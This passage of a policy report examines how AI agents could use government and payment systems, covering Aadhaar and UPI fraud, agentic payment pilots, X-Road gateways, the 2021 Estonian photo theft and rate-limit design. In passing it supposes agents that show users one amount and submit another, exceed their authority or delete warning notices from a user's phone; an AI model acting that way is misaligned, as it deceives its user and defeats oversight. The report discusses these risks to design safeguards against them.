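Banks reported 3,319 frauds involving AePS or other uses of Aadhaar in the year to March 2026, worth Rs 21.9 million, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026). These made up more than half of the digital payment frauds banks reported, but only 6% of the money. Banks had reported 366 the year before, but the increase is poor evidence of a trend because the category was new that year, and since July 2024 banks have reported only fraud committed against the bank itself.

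#### Countermeasures and their effect

UIDAI's main response was a check for live fingers, which took effect on 28 February 2023. Scanners now send an image of the fingerprint along with the usual map of its ridges, and a machine learning model looks for signs of a fake. The government told parliament that the check stops every attempt with a false finger and that a few organisations had asked for more time to adopt it (Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, *New Security Mechanism for Aadhaar Based Fingerprint Authentication*, 2023). Biometric Update's *Missing fingerprint liveness detection opens the door for Aadhaar spoofing attacks* reports that fraudsters used prints from Karnataka's property records to withdraw money where the check was missing.

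NPCI's monthly losses fell from Rs 1.9 million in February 2023 to Rs 0.8 million in April and Rs 0.9 million in May. This is weak evidence that the check worked. Losses had fallen even more sharply in April 2021, long before the check existed, and the 2023 fall only returned them to roughly the previous autumn's level. Many victims also notice a theft late, so the figures for the last months may have been incomplete. The check probably helped, but two months of data are too few to measure how much.

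NPCI also capped AePS withdrawals and shop payments at Rs 50,000 a month and asked banks to let customers switch off AePS debits. The cap is about nine times the usual loss, so it limits the largest losses but would not have prevented Radha's loss of Rs 6,300. Switching off debits would have prevented it, but only if she had known about the option and had not needed AePS herself.

Other measures deal with the correspondents, who must now give their own biometrics for each transaction. MicroSave found that some correspondents had sold their login to a stranger for as much as Rs 10,000. Some companies that manage correspondents noticed more fraud among those who had signed up online, and one went back to checking correspondents in person. Since January 2026, the Reserve Bank of India's *Aadhaar Enabled Payment System* (2025) has required banks to verify correspondents' identity, verify it again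 after three months of inactivity, and monitor the location, volume and speed of their transactions. It is too early to judge the effect. The same precautions would suit a public body that registers companies to run AI agents, because a dormant or sold registration is as useful to a fraudster as a correspondent's login.

Face recognition had a similar history. In 2022 NPCI told banks that they could add it, starting with customer verification and transactions that move no money (NPCI, *Abridged Minutes of 33rd AePS Steering Committee Meeting*, 2022). By July 2025 it was urging them to finish the rollout on mobile devices (NPCI, *Abridged Minutes of 39th AePS Steering Committee Meeting*, 2025). *NPCI Discontinued Face Authentication for AePS* (Maniyar, 2026) reports that NPCI has since stopped it for cash withdrawals and shop payments because fraudsters got past it with photographs and videos,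 but still allows it for balance enquiries. Maniyar's employer sells fingerprint and iris scanners, and NPCI does not seem to have published a notice, so the report needs confirmation. If it is right, NPCI has returned to something close to its cautious 2022 plan.

Even a perfect fingerprint check would not stop all AePS fraud. MicroSave describes correspondents who tell a customer that a successful withdrawal has failed and ask her to scan her finger again, and others who enter a larger amount than she requested. In both cases the fingerprint is genuine and the customer is present, but the correspondent controls the screen, and a customer who can't read the receipt can't see what she is approving. An AI agent that shows its user one amount and submits another creates the same problem.

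### One-time codes when an agent can read messages

One-time codes used to be fair evidence that a person was taking part, because somebody had to read six digits on a phone and type them into a website. A phone assistant with permission to read messages can now do this in a second or two, without the person seeing anything. A correct code now shows only that someone, or some software, has access to messages for the registered number.

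Asha might ask such an assistant to find her a loan while she goes back to her sewing. The assistant enters her Aadhaar number, and UIDAI sends a code to her phone. The assistant reads the code and enters it, and the bank receives her details. If the Account Aggregator also relies on a code, the assistant can approve the release of her bank records too. Each system records that Asha passed the check and consented, although she gave only a general instruction. She may be happy with the result, but if she later objects to the interest rate, the bank can't show that she saw it.

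Codes still help against a stranger who knows only her Aadhaar number, so an office need not drop them everywhere, but it should stop treating them as proof that the person is present. India already makes that distinction for many pensioners, who have to prove once a year that they are alive. The digital version uses a fingerprint, iris or face. If a code were enough, a relative with a dead pensioner's phone could keep collecting the pension for years.

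Banks are partly moving away from codes. The Reserve Bank's 2025 authentication rules do not require banks to stop texting codes, according to *India's digital payment authentication rules updated, biometrics providers ready* (Biometric Update). But *India pushes device biometrics across UPI and card payments* (Burt, 2026) describes new payment options that replace codes with passkeys and with the fingerprint or face check on a customer's own phone. People made 611 million UPI payments with biometrics in June 2026, according to *Why Biometric Authentication Is Becoming The Next Big Thing In UPI Payments* (Open Magazine, 2026).

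With a passkey, the phone holds a secret key and signs a request with it only after the owner unlocks the key. The website checks the signature instead of sending a code that an agent could read. This is much better evidence that a person acted, but an agent that can operate a password manager may be able to use passkeys stored there. The signature also doesn't show whether the owner read the screen before touching the sensor.

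### Steps that need a fresh act by the person

An office should ask for fresh approval, such as a fingerprint or a passkey, only at steps that give someone new powers, commit the person to a statement or redirect money. People who approve twenty requests a day soon stop reading them.

| Step | Fresh act by the person? |
|---|---|
| Look up public rules | No |
| Check a claim's status under an existing mandate | No |
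| Enrol for the first time | Yes, with a live check or in person |
| Create or widen a mandate | Yes, on a device the agent doesn't control |
| Share records with a new recipient | Yes, after seeing the recipient, purpose and period |
| Fetch the same records again within an existing consent | No, but notify the person |
| Submit a claim or sign a declaration | Yes, after seeing the answers |
| Make a small payment within an agreed cap | No, but notify the person |
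| Change bank details | Yes, with a warning to the old contact details |
| Change the registered phone number | Yes, with a warning to the old number and a delay |

The phone number needs at least as much protection as the bank account, because a thief who changes it receives all the later codes and warnings. It is easy to overlook because changing it moves no money.

Requiring biometrics for every new action would shut out some honest people. Manual work wears down fingerprints, many people share a phone, and in an experiment in Jharkhand, Aadhaar checks caused some entitled households to lose part of their food rations. An office therefore needs to offer another way to give approval, such as a visit to the counter, and to confirm that approval just as carefully.

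A fresh act also does little to protect someone whom a fraudster has deceived. In authorised push payment fraud, victims make the transfer themselves because a caller has claimed to be from the police or the bank. The Reserve Bank published a discussion paper on such fraud in April 2026. According to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes 'Trusted Person' Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026), the Reserve Bank has since proposed letting a trusted person approve a customer's online transfers, and has dropped an earlier plan for a compulsory one-hour delay. A trusted person may notice a trick the victim missed, but could also be the one taking the money. Some people also have nobody to name, so a benefit office should offer this only as an option.

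### Payments that agents can start

India has been more willing to let agents read public data than to let them pay. The statistics ministry has a trial MCP server that lets AI tools query official figures such as consumer prices. As in Boston, the data is already public.

Payments are harder because UPI was designed for human users. An ordinary payment needs a PIN and a phone tied to the account. *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network* (Apetrei, 2026) describes two existing features that NPCI's pilots use to get around this. UPI Circle lets an account holder delegate payments to someone else, which could include an AI agent. Reserve Pay lets the account holder set money aside for several later payments, and banks currently limit each reserve to about $105 (Rs 10,000) and 90 days.

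With Reserve Pay, an agent that goes wrong can spend only what its user has set aside. But the limit applies to each reserve, so someone with reserves at five shops could lose Rs 50,000. The 90-day expiry helps people who try an agent once and forget about it.

In October 2025 NPCI, OpenAI and the payments company Razorpay began a pilot in which people could order groceries from BigBasket through ChatGPT. Axis Bank and Airtel Payments Bank took part. According to Business Today's *Razorpay, NPCI, OpenAI launch pilot for agentic payments* (2025), the agent could pay only after the user's explicit approval, and the user could track payments and withdraw permission immediately. PYMNTS's *Razorpay, NPCI and OpenAI Test Agentic Payments in India* describes users authorising the agent in advance, up to a set spending limit. These are different kinds of consent, because a user who only sets a limit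 agrees to purchases before seeing what they are or what they cost.

A similar pilot with Anthropic's Claude followed in February 2026, covering BigBasket, Zomato and Swiggy Instamart, as Patil (2026) reports in *NPCI, Anthropic test AI-driven shopping pilot using UPI payments*. The companies do not seem to have published how many orders went wrong in either pilot, how many payments users disputed or whether anyone committed fraud, so the pilots show that the connection works but not that it is safe.

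In June 2026 the payments company Pine Labs went further with a protocol called P3P. The customer authorises an agent once, and the agent then chooses, negotiates and pays without asking again, according to ANI's *Pine Labs Launches AI Agentic Payment Protocol for Frictionless UPI Transactions* (2026). The first company to use it sells digital gold, which an agent can buy when the price reaches a target. Advance consent suits this purchase fairly well because the customer can state the condition exactly, whereas an instruction such as "claim whatever I'm entitled to" is much vaguer.

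NPCI planned to launch a national standard, the Unified Agentic Protocol, in Mumbai on 10 September 2026, but told the industry the evening before that the launch would not go ahead. The protocol would register and verify agents and check the limits of their authority without changing the underlying payment system. Business Standard's *UPI's AI protocol temporarily on hold as NPCI builds safeguards* (2026) reports that it needs the Reserve Bank's clearance and that NPCI expected to spend the next few months on user protection, liability and rules for agents that exceed their authority. The delay is reasonable because someone has to bear the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing, and the rules can be hard on intermediaries. In AePS, banks deduct disputed money from the companies that manage correspondents before anyone has settled who was at fault.

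A public body could use capped payments for parking fines or licence fees, where the money leaves the user's own account and the user has agreed to the limit. A benefit claim sends money the other way, so a cap on Asha's spending would protect her but not an office that pays her a benefit she is not entitled to. Like Ruth's mandate, Asha's fingerprint and consent don't show that a claim is true, so the office has to check the claim against records that someone else keeps.

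## Connecting agents to government records: what X-Road shows

If Ruth Cole tells the housing office that she lives alone, the office can check the population register to see who else lives at her address. Estonian organisations make checks like this through X-Road, a data exchange layer that Estonia launched in 2001. A data exchange layer is shared infrastructure that organisations' systems use to send each other authenticated, logged requests. Each organisation keeps its own data and answers only the requests it has agreed to answer, so there is no central database that everyone can search. Finland also uses X-Road, and Ukraine built its own Trembita system on the same design.

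### How one request travels

To join X-Road as a member, the housing office needs certificates, digital documents in which an approved authority confirms who holds a particular key. One certificate is for the key that signs the office's messages, and another identifies its security server, the computer that handles its X-Road traffic. The office also needs a contract with the population register. The register's administrator then gives the office's system access to one service, which lists the people registered at an address. Until then, the office can't use any of the register's services.

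A central server keeps the list of members and approved authorities, and every security server downloads a copy. Ruth's data never passes through the central server.

The Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS), which Estonia and Finland set up to develop X-Road, sets out each check in a technical document, NIIS's *X-Road* (2015). With some steps combined, the office's question travels like this:

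1. A caseworker opens Ruth's claim. The office's system sends the question to the office's security server, naming itself and the service it wants.
2. The security server checks that it knows this system. On the strictest setting, the system also has to present its own certificate.
3. The security server looks up the register's security server and opens an encrypted connection. Each server checks that the other's certificate is genuine and still valid.
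4. The office's server signs the question with the office's key, saves a copy in its log and sends it.
5. The register's server checks that the office's system may use this service and that the signature is valid. It logs the question and passes it to the register.
6. The register looks up the address and replies. Its server adds a hash of the question, a short code that would come out differently if anyone had changed the text. It then signs the answer, logs it and sends it back.
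7. The office's server checks the signature and compares the hash with the question it sent. If both are right, it logs the answer and passes it to the office's system.
8. At intervals, each server has an outside authority time-stamp its latest log entries, which proves that they existed by then.

One time stamp covers a whole batch of messages. According to NIIS's *X-Road Architecture* (2015), the load on the time-stamping service depends on the number of security servers rather than the number of messages. A surge in requests from agents would therefore not overload that service, but it could overload the register, which has to process every request.

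If Ruth appeals, the office can prove what it asked, what the register returned, and that nobody has changed either message since, but only if someone has kept the log. NIIS's *X-Road Security Architecture* (2019) explains that a security server copies its log to archive files and, by default, deletes the archived entries from its database after 30 days. The administrator has to move the files to long-term storage, and can switch off the logging of message contents. Appeals and fraud investigations often take longer than a month, so before an office opens a service to agents, it should decide how long to keep these files.

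### What X-Road leaves to its members

X-Road identifies organisations and relies on each of them to identify its own users. A request can include the user's personal code and a case number, but NIIS's *X-Road* (2018), which covers the newer message format, makes both fields optional. X-Road doesn't check that they are true. If a caseworker uses a colleague's login, the register receives the colleague's code in a message validly signed by the office.

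X-Road doesn't check whether the office needed the information either. It grants access to a service, not to particular people's records, so a caseworker could look up an ex-partner's record as easily as Ruth's. The register's operator can reduce this risk by requiring a case number and asking the office to account for a sample of requests. It can also offer a narrower service, such as one that returns only whether another adult lives at the address. In Latvia, a separate platform for sharing government data, DAGR, has let data holders restrict access record by record since December 2024, according to the Danish Agency for Digital Government's *Agenda* (2026) for a Nordic-Baltic meeting.

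X-Road also cannot show that a claim is true. If Ruth's lodger never registered at her flat, the register will show that she lives alone, and X-Road will deliver that record with valid signatures. An honest claim could also look false because a former lodger forgot to register a new address.

### What X-Road 8 will change

X-Road 8, the next major version, had not been released by 5 December 2026, but NIIS plans to release it in the week of 14 December (Kivimäki, *X-Road 8 “Spaceship” is cleared for launch!*, 2026). A trial version came out in May, but NIIS warns against using it for real services (*X-Road v8.0.0-beta2 Release Notes*, 2026). The latest stable version is 7.8.3, released in September (NIIS, *X-Road v7.8 Release Notes*, 2026).

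The most important change for agents is the usage agreement. At present, a register can only allow or refuse an organisation's access to a service. In X-Road 8, registers will also be able to set further conditions and state how the recipient may use the data. For example, the tax office could supply Ruth's wages for one benefit claim and forbid any other use. As with India's Account Aggregators, though, the software can't enforce such terms once the recipient has a copy.

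X-Road 8 will also give members digital credentials that prove their membership. Other kinds could follow, and Kivimäki suggests one for security servers that meet defined security requirements. A register could then reject requests from any server without that credential.

A feature called "light context" will let organisations use some services without a security server of their own. Each provider will decide which of its services to offer this way, according to NIIS's *Development roadmap*. The feature is due in version 8.1, planned for the third quarter of 2027.

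None of these changes is specifically for AI agents, and members will still have to check their own users. Systems that already work with X-Road 7 will work with X-Road 8 without changes, so a public body that wants to connect agents has little reason to wait for the new version.

### Connecting agents through a gateway

Ruth's agent could fill in her claim more accurately if it could get her wage records from the tax office. The safest way to do this is through a gateway, a program that receives requests from agents, checks them and sends its own requests to the registers. An X-Road member runs the gateway and is responsible for every request the gateway sends. The member could be the housing office, the body that runs the state portal or a company that the register owners have accepted.

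Suppose the agent asks for Ruth's wages for the past three months. The gateway checks the operator's signature and looks up Ruth's mandate, which would have to include permission to read her wages. It then sends the tax office a request signed with the gateway owner's key. The gateway should take Ruth's personal code from the mandate, not from the agent's message, so that the agent can't get someone else's wages by changing a few digits. It returns only the three monthly figures from her tax file.

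X-Road already allows a similar arrangement. NIIS's *Third Party Representation Extension for the X-Road Message Protocol* describes portals that send queries for institutions that are not members and may not even qualify for membership. The portal signs the query and forwards the answer, if its agreement with the register permits this. Its designers had institutions in mind, but the same fields would suit an agent's operator. A request for Ruth's wages might include these entries:

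| Field | Entry | What the tax office learns |
|---|---|---|
| X-Road-Client | The gateway | Which member answers for the request |
| X-Road-Represented-Party | Example Ltd, operator R-112 | Which outside company will receive the data |
| X-Road-UserId | Ruth's personal code | Whose instruction led to the request |
| X-Road-Issue | Mandate HB-20418 | The stated reason for the request |
| An extra field for the agent | A-7713 | Which agent asked |

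Only the first field is compulsory in X-Road, so the tax office should reject any request from the gateway that leaves the others blank. It may also want to see the mandate instead of relying on the gateway. The gateway can attach a signed copy as a security token, but NIIS's *Security Token Extension for the X-Road Message Protocol* (2017) notes that the security server does not check the token, so the tax office would have to. By default, the servers also save the token in unencrypted logs, so it should expire within minutes.

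If the housing office runs the gateway, it should register the gateway separately from its caseworkers' system. The tax office can then give the gateway access to fewer services than the caseworkers have. If something goes wrong, the organisation that runs X-Road can block the gateway centrally without cutting off the caseworkers.

#### Why agents should not become members

A member's signature is useful because the member is an organisation that has signed contracts and can lose its access. Making every agent a member might seem more transparent, because each would sign its own requests, but an agent has no such stake, since its user can delete it and start another in a minute.

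Register administrators also couldn't handle the work, because they decide which members may use each service. Faced with thousands of applications from agents, they would probably start approving them automatically, and could then no longer learn much from an agent's membership. Every security server would also have to keep downloading a constantly changing list of members. Light context would remove the need for a security server, but administrators would still need someone to hold responsible.

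These objections don't apply to operators. A company that runs agents for thousands of people could reasonably become a member and run its own gateway, if the registers agreed. A small operator might not need its own server, because one security server can host several organisations.

But if a gateway breaks down, all the agents that use it lose access. Its owner can also read the data that passes through it, which India's Account Aggregators cannot do, and the registers have to rely on the owner to request data only about people who have given permission. Several gateways, each with access to a few services, would limit the damage one of them could do. The greatest danger is that a gateway with poor checks will put a genuine government signature on a forged request.

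### The theft of 286,438 identity photographs

A failed check of this kind let a thief download 286,438 photographs from Estonia's database of identity documents in July 2021, equivalent to more than a fifth of the country's population. The figure comes from RIA's *The Police and Border Guard Board and the Information System Authority stopped* (2021), and its *Olukord Eesti küberruumis* (2022) repeats it. Earlier that month, a separate fault had exposed the names and personal codes of more than 300,000 people connected with companies and other organisations. RIA found no link between the two incidents.

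RIA, the Information System Authority, ran a service that let people download their own document photo. To get someone else's, the thief needed that person's name and personal code, which anyone could find in public registers. He used them to forge a digital certificate, and the service treated him as that person. He repeated the request for one person after another. Requests were supposed to pass checks in five subsystems, but one of RIA's applications did not properly check whether they were valid. Two days after announcing the theft, RIA (2021) acknowledged that the flaw was several years old.

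X-Road does not seem to have failed. RIA traced the flaw to its own application, and its accounts do not mention X-Road or suggest that anyone broke its signatures. They don't make clear whether the photos travelled over X-Road. If they did, X-Road would have treated the requests as valid because they came from a genuine government service. The thief got past the check on the end user, which X-Road leaves to its members. A gateway that accepted forged mandates would have the same weakness.

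Properly validating the certificate should have stopped the theft at the first photo. The service could also have limited the number of downloads, but the two most obvious limits would have done little. ERR News' *Hacker downloads close to 300,000 personal ID photos* reports that the thief used 9,000 internet addresses, an average of about 32 photos per address, so a limit of 50 per address might have stopped only a small part of the theft. A limit per person would have been no better, because each request seemed to come from a different person requesting one photo.

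A limit on the whole service would have worked much better. RIA did not say how many photos people normally downloaded, but suppose it was 500 a day and the service had paused after 2,000 downloads until someone investigated. Even if staff had found nothing wrong and restarted the service every morning, the thief would have needed 143 days. A pause inconveniences honest users, but most can wait a day for a copy of their own photo.

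RIA also had an early warning on 16 July, when SK ID Solutions, a company that provides Estonia's digital identity services, reported more queries than usual. RIA discovered the mass download and closed the service on 21 July, and police arrested a suspect two days later. RIA did not say how many photos he downloaded between 16 and 21 July, so it is unclear how many an automatic pause on 16 July would have protected.

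Keeping records in separate databases did limit the damage. The thief got photos, names and personal codes but nothing else from people's identity documents, and RIA said these were not enough to sign in to a government service or make a payment. A gateway that could query the tax, health and population registers would remove much of that protection.

### Letting people see who consulted their data

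Estonians can check the data tracker on the state portal, but most have no reason to unless they already suspect misuse. Even if the tracker had covered the photo service in 2021, it might have been misleading, because it would probably have shown each victim downloading their own photo.

Ukraine plans to notify people when an official requests their data through Trembita, so they won't have to check for themselves. The Diia app will show them who asked, when and why. The government approved the system in October 2025, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *“Diia” will notify Ukrainians about revision of their data in the registers* (2025). People won't be notified if the request relates to a criminal investigation, counterintelligence or counterterrorism, according to Bulin's *Ukrainians will be able to find out who is viewing their data*. The e-Governance Academy, an Estonian organisation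 that advises governments, adds that people will be able to ask about a suspicious request or file a complaint. In February 2026, the plan was to finish adding the notices to the app by the middle of the year.

Notices like these could have exposed the Estonian theft quickly. A message such as "You downloaded your document photo at 3.14 this morning" would have puzzled anyone who had been asleep. Even if only one victim in a thousand had reported it, RIA would have had 286 complaints. The system has to notify people about requests made in their own name as well as those from officials, because an impostor's request looks exactly like one of their own.

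The main difficulty is the number of notices. Trembita handles about a billion exchanges a month, and Diia has about 23 million active users, according to the Agency for Digital Government. If every exchange concerned one Diia user, each user would get an average of about 43 notices a month. The real number would be lower, because some exchanges concern companies or people without the app, but many users would still stop reading the notices. A better system would put routine exchanges in a monthly summary and send an immediate notice for unusual ones, such as the first request from a new agent.

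Like the tracker, notices can reveal misuse by an agent only if they identify the agent. If Ruth's notice says that the housing office looked up her wages, she will assume a caseworker did it. The notice should say that Example Ltd's rent assistant requested them under the mandate she approved on 1 March. She can then see that an agent she dismissed last week is still reading her file, or that one she asked to report a rent increase has been looking at her medical records. The gateway therefore has to pass on the operator, agent and mandate number with every request, and the notice system has to display them in plain language.

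Even a clear notice that Example Ltd received Ruth's wage data won't tell her if the company later sold it. The reason given in the notice is only what the requester entered. Her own agent may also be able to delete messages on her phone before she sees them, so at least some notices should go somewhere the agent can't access, such as her postal address.

People also read notices only after the gateway has released their data. A thief who starts at midnight could collect thousands of records before the first victim wakes up, so the gateway needs to limit how many records it releases overnight.

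## Setting rate limits and quotas

A rate limit caps how many requests a given key, person, account or operator may make in a period. For example, a gateway might release no more than 2,000 records a night. A cap over a longer period, such as a month or a year, is usually called a quota. Limits are cheap to run and need no judgement from staff. How well they work depends mostly on what the public body counts, because a limit per account does little to restrain someone who can open another account for free.

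### How a token bucket works

Many APIs use a method called the token bucket. Imagine that Ruth's agent has a bucket that holds up to 10 tokens. Each request uses one token, and the system adds a new one every minute until the bucket is full. When the bucket is full, the agent can send 10 requests at once. After that it can send one a minute, and the system refuses any requests beyond that.

If the bucket holds B tokens and refills at rate r, the number of requests that can pass in time t is at most:

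B + rt

A token bucket that holds 10 tokens and refills at one token a minute allows at most 10 + 60 = 70 requests in an hour, or 10 + 1,440 = 1,450 in a day. The size of the bucket matters most over short periods, and the refill rate matters most over long ones. This suits an agent that needs eight pieces of information at once to fill in a form and then nothing for a week. A thief who copies one record after another soon empties the bucket and is then limited to one request a minute.

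A simpler method is to count requests in fixed periods. Companies House, the British company register, allows 600 requests in five minutes. A program that sends 600 at the end of one period and 600 at the start of the next can get 1,200 through in about two seconds. A token bucket that holds 50 tokens and refills at the same average rate, two a second, would let through at most 54 in that time. The difference would matter for wage records, though it hardly matters for public company data.

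Limits on each agent don't protect the service as a whole. If 20,000 agents each have Ruth's limit and all start at nine, they can send 200,000 requests at once and then 333 a second. A register that can answer 100 a second would fail even though every agent kept to its limit. The public body should therefore set an overall limit as well as the limits on each agent, which are still needed because one busy operator could otherwise use all of the overall limit. It should also reserve some capacity for its own staff and for people using the website.

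### Refusals, retries and status notices

When a program exceeds a limit, a web server usually replies with code 429, "too many requests". The reply can include the number of seconds to wait before trying again. Without that number, an agent may retry every second or tell its user that the claim has failed.

A service should vary how long it tells agents to wait before trying again. If it tells 5,000 agents to come back in exactly 60 seconds, their requests will all arrive in the same second. Spreading the delays between 60 and 180 seconds reduces this to about 42 requests a second. Each claim also needs its own reference number, so that an agent that loses its connection can resend the claim and get the original receipt instead of opening a second claim.

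Refusing a status query does little harm, but refusing a claim two minutes before the deadline could cost someone a month's benefit. An office that is too busy to process a claim should still accept it, record the time and process it later.

Many status queries are unnecessary. If Ruth's agent checks her claim every ten minutes for 30 days, it sends 4,320 requests to learn about perhaps three changes. The office could instead notify the agent of each change. Notices sometimes get lost, so the agent should still be able to check once a day. For 100,000 claimants, notices and daily checks would total about 3.3 million messages a month, instead of 432 million requests.

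### India's limits on payment messages

Repeated status checks brought down much of India's UPI payment system on 12 April 2025. According to Outlook Money's *UPI Outage Attributed To Surge In API Calls From Banks, Says NPCI*, some banks kept asking whether payments had gone through, including payments from previous days, without waiting for a reply. For nearly two hours only about half of payments succeeded, and for the next three hours about 80% did. UPI runs from three sites so that it can survive a breakdown at one, but this did not protect it from too many requests. NPCI told the banks to stop the checks, and payments were back to normal at 4.40 pm.

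The banks may already have been exceeding a limit on status checks. An industry participant told Business Standard (*UPI outages*, 2025) that nobody enforced the existing limits because the system worked with trusted partners. The banks had no fraudulent purpose and NPCI knew who they were, but it still needed to enforce a limit. A government service would likewise need to enforce one on a well-known AI company if its agents all started checking their users' claims at once.

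IANS's *NPCI directs banks to limit ‘check transaction’ API usage* reports that by the end of April NPCI had told banks to wait 90 seconds before first checking a payment's status. A circular in May covered ten kinds of request. Upstox's *Balance checks to autopay mandates* (2025) quotes it as allowing at most three status checks per payment, preferably within two hours. From 1 August, users could check their balance up to 50 times a day on each app and list their linked accounts up to 25 times. During the busiest hours, 10 am to 1 pm and 5 pm to 9.30 pm, the circular also restricted requests that customers had not started themselves, and it moved automatic payments outside those hours. Banks that break the rules risk penalties or a ban on taking new customers.

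NPCI also reduced the need for balance checks by requiring banks to send the new balance with each transaction notice. This is probably a better measure than the daily cap of 50 checks, which few people would reach by hand but an agent checking every ten minutes would exceed, with 144 a day. Onmanorama's *New UPI rules effective from August 1* (2025) adds that apps can no longer check balances automatically and that only the user can start a check. If someone tells an agent in January to watch her balance, it is unclear whether she has started the check it makes in June. A public body that writes a similar rule should say whether a standing instruction like this counts as the user starting each check.

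It is hard to tell how much the caps helped. NPCI's downtime record lists 300 minutes of disruption in April 2025 and none from May to August. But the caps on balance checks began only in August, so they can't explain the lack of disruption from May to July. The April order on status checks might explain it, although disruptions were already rare. The record lists unscheduled downtime in only one month between January 2020 and February 2025.

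The record also omits some disruptions. Its 300 minutes match the five hours on 12 April, although Outlook Money describes that outage as the third in a week. Another disruption followed on 7 August, days after the caps took effect. NPCI blamed faults at a few banks, according to StartupTalky's *NPCI Blames Partner Bank Glitches for UPI Outage Affecting Millions*, and did not count it as downtime. Shinde's *Scaling UPI* credits the caps with stabilising the network but gives no figures. It also reports that small payment firms find it hardest to monitor their own requests. A charity that runs an agent for its clients would probably have the same difficulty, so a public body could give operators a tool that shows how much of their limit they have used.

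### What to count

A public body can count requests from a network address, an API key, an operator, a person, a device or a bank account.

| Unit | What a limit can stop | How someone gets round it | Honest people it can hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network address | One computer that sends thousands of requests | By using many addresses | Households, library users and people whose agents run in the same data centre |
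| API key | A faulty program that repeats itself | By registering for more keys | Users of a popular app with a single key |
| Operator | One company that spreads requests over many keys | By setting up another company | Customers of a large operator |
| Person | Repeated claims in one name | By using stolen identities | People with several genuine claims |
| Device | Many accounts on one phone or computer | By buying or imitating more devices | Families who share a phone, and clients of an advice centre |
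| Bank account | Many payments to one thief | By opening, buying or borrowing more accounts | Families who share an account, and people whose care home handles their money |

No single type of limit is best for everything. A limit per API key protects a server from a programming error, but most fraudsters would stay below it. A limit per operator is useful when a company's agents misbehave, but the right number depends on the company's size. A cap of 1,000 claims a day would be generous for a start-up with 200 users but too low for a company with a million. The cap could rise with the number of mandates, but a dishonest operator could invent users to raise it, so the office should increase it slowly, and only after checking some of the operator's claims.

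A limit per person works well against one real person who makes too many requests. Schmitz and colleagues give the example of "vexatious litigants", who may be entitled to file each lawsuit but overwhelm a court with the total. They recommend digital identity partly because it lets a computer enforce such limits. More than 100 jurisdictions have some form of digital identity, though the quality varies greatly.

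A limit per person won't stop a thief who uses stolen identities. If he has 5,000 of them and files one $3,000 claim in each name, he stays within even a limit of one claim per lifetime. He can have all the money sent to a single bank account if the office allows it.

Now suppose the office pays no more than three claims into any one account. The thief then needs 1,667 accounts for his 5,000 claims. If each account costs $200 to open or buy, he spends $333,400. He still makes a large profit if all the claims succeed, because they are worth $15 million. But if the office's other checks let through only one claim in 50, he collects $300,000 and loses money. The cap therefore works best alongside good checks. It also forces him to deal with banks, which have their own identity checks and may notice him before the office does.

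### Three tax refunds per bank account

The United States has a cap like this for tax refunds. Since January 2015, the Internal Revenue Service has paid no more than three refunds electronically into one bank account or prepaid card, according to the IRS's *Direct deposit limits*. It sends any further refunds as paper cheques, which take about four weeks if the return has no other problems. It also sends the taxpayer a notice explaining the delay.

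The cap delays refunds to honest people but doesn't deny them. A couple who file jointly might share an account with a grandmother, an adult daughter and a teenage son with a summer job. If all four returns are due refunds, the last refund to be paid will come as a cheque, even if it belongs to the person who needs the money most. Taxgirl's *IRS Imposes New Limits On Tax Refunds By Direct Deposit* points out that the IRS makes no exception for families.

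Some of these families are breaking another rule anyway, because the Bureau of the Fiscal Service, which makes payments for the US government, says a refund should go only into an account in the taxpayer's name, a spouse's name or both. But people often share an account because they can't get their own, so a benefit office that copied the cap would need to make exceptions easy to request. It could also register care homes and others who lawfully receive money for many people, and check those accounts separately.

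The cap also relies on paper cheques, which the US government is phasing out. IBTimes UK's *830K US Taxpayers Receive IRS Refund Delay Notice for Paper Check Requests* describes notices giving people a choice between supplying bank details within 30 days and waiting six weeks for a cheque. The notices don't concern the three-refund cap, but they show how a fallback can get worse after an agency has set a limit that depends on it. If cheques disappeared altogether, the family would have no way to receive its fourth refund.

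The IRS adopted other defences against identity theft in the same period, so it is hard to tell how much fraud the cap prevented. The case for the cap is that most taxpayers never notice it, while a thief who wants thousands of refunds needs hundreds of accounts.

### Train tickets and driving tests

Limits have a different purpose when a service has a fixed number of places, because they can affect who gets one.

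Indian Railways sells a share of its seats shortly before travel, under a scheme called Tatkal. Touts use bots to buy these tickets and resell them. The Ministry of Railways' *Illegal E-Ticketing* (2023) lists several limits that were in place by February 2023. A user could book 12 tickets a month, or 24 after verifying their identity with Aadhaar. The website logged out anyone who made more than 25 enquiries in a session between 8 am and noon. It also required users to take at least 20 seconds to fill in the form for one or two passengers, and at least another 20 to pay. Authorised agents could not book until 15 minutes after sales opened.

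These limits did not keep the bots out. Deccan Herald's *Railways to mandate e-Aadhaar for Tatkal tickets* reports that in 2025 bots still accounted for up to half of login attempts in the first five minutes of Tatkal sales. By then the railways had blocked 25 million bogus accounts, which at 12 tickets each could in theory have booked 300 million tickets a month without exceeding the cap. The minimum time also did little, because a bot can wait exactly 20 seconds and still finish before someone who has to type four names.

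The railways then required Aadhaar verification for Tatkal tickets, which made it harder to use many accounts. They had earlier made new users without Aadhaar verification wait three days before booking. In December 2025 the railways minister told parliament that confirmed Tatkal tickets now stayed available about 65% longer on 322 trains, according to The Free Press Journal's *Aadhaar-OTP Boosts Tatkal Fairness*.

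That is a better measure of success than the number of accounts blocked, because passengers benefit directly from having more time. But the railways also used new anti-bot software and deactivated 30.2 million suspicious accounts during the year, so the Aadhaar check may not explain all of the improvement. The check can limit how many tickets each person buys, but it can't ensure that a person is doing the buying, because it relies on a one-time code that an agent may be able to read.

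Britain has gone further with driving tests and banned outsiders from booking them. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) wanted to stop companies from taking scarce test slots and reselling them for more than the official fee (£62 on weekdays). DVSA's *End of the road for unofficial driving test booking services* (2026) explains the new rules. Since 12 May 2026, only learners have been allowed to book and manage their tests, so even driving instructors can no longer do it for them. DVSA had already cut the number of changes allowed per booking from six to two, and since 9 June learners have been able to move a test only to one of the three nearest centres.

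The limit on changes restricts something resellers need to do much more often than learners. DVSA's *Changes to driving test booking rules in 2026* explains that moving a test to a new date and town at the same time uses one change, and correcting an address uses none. If DVSA moves the test, for example because of snow, the learner gets two changes again. A learner who has used both changes can still cancel and book again, with a full refund if they give at least ten working days' notice.

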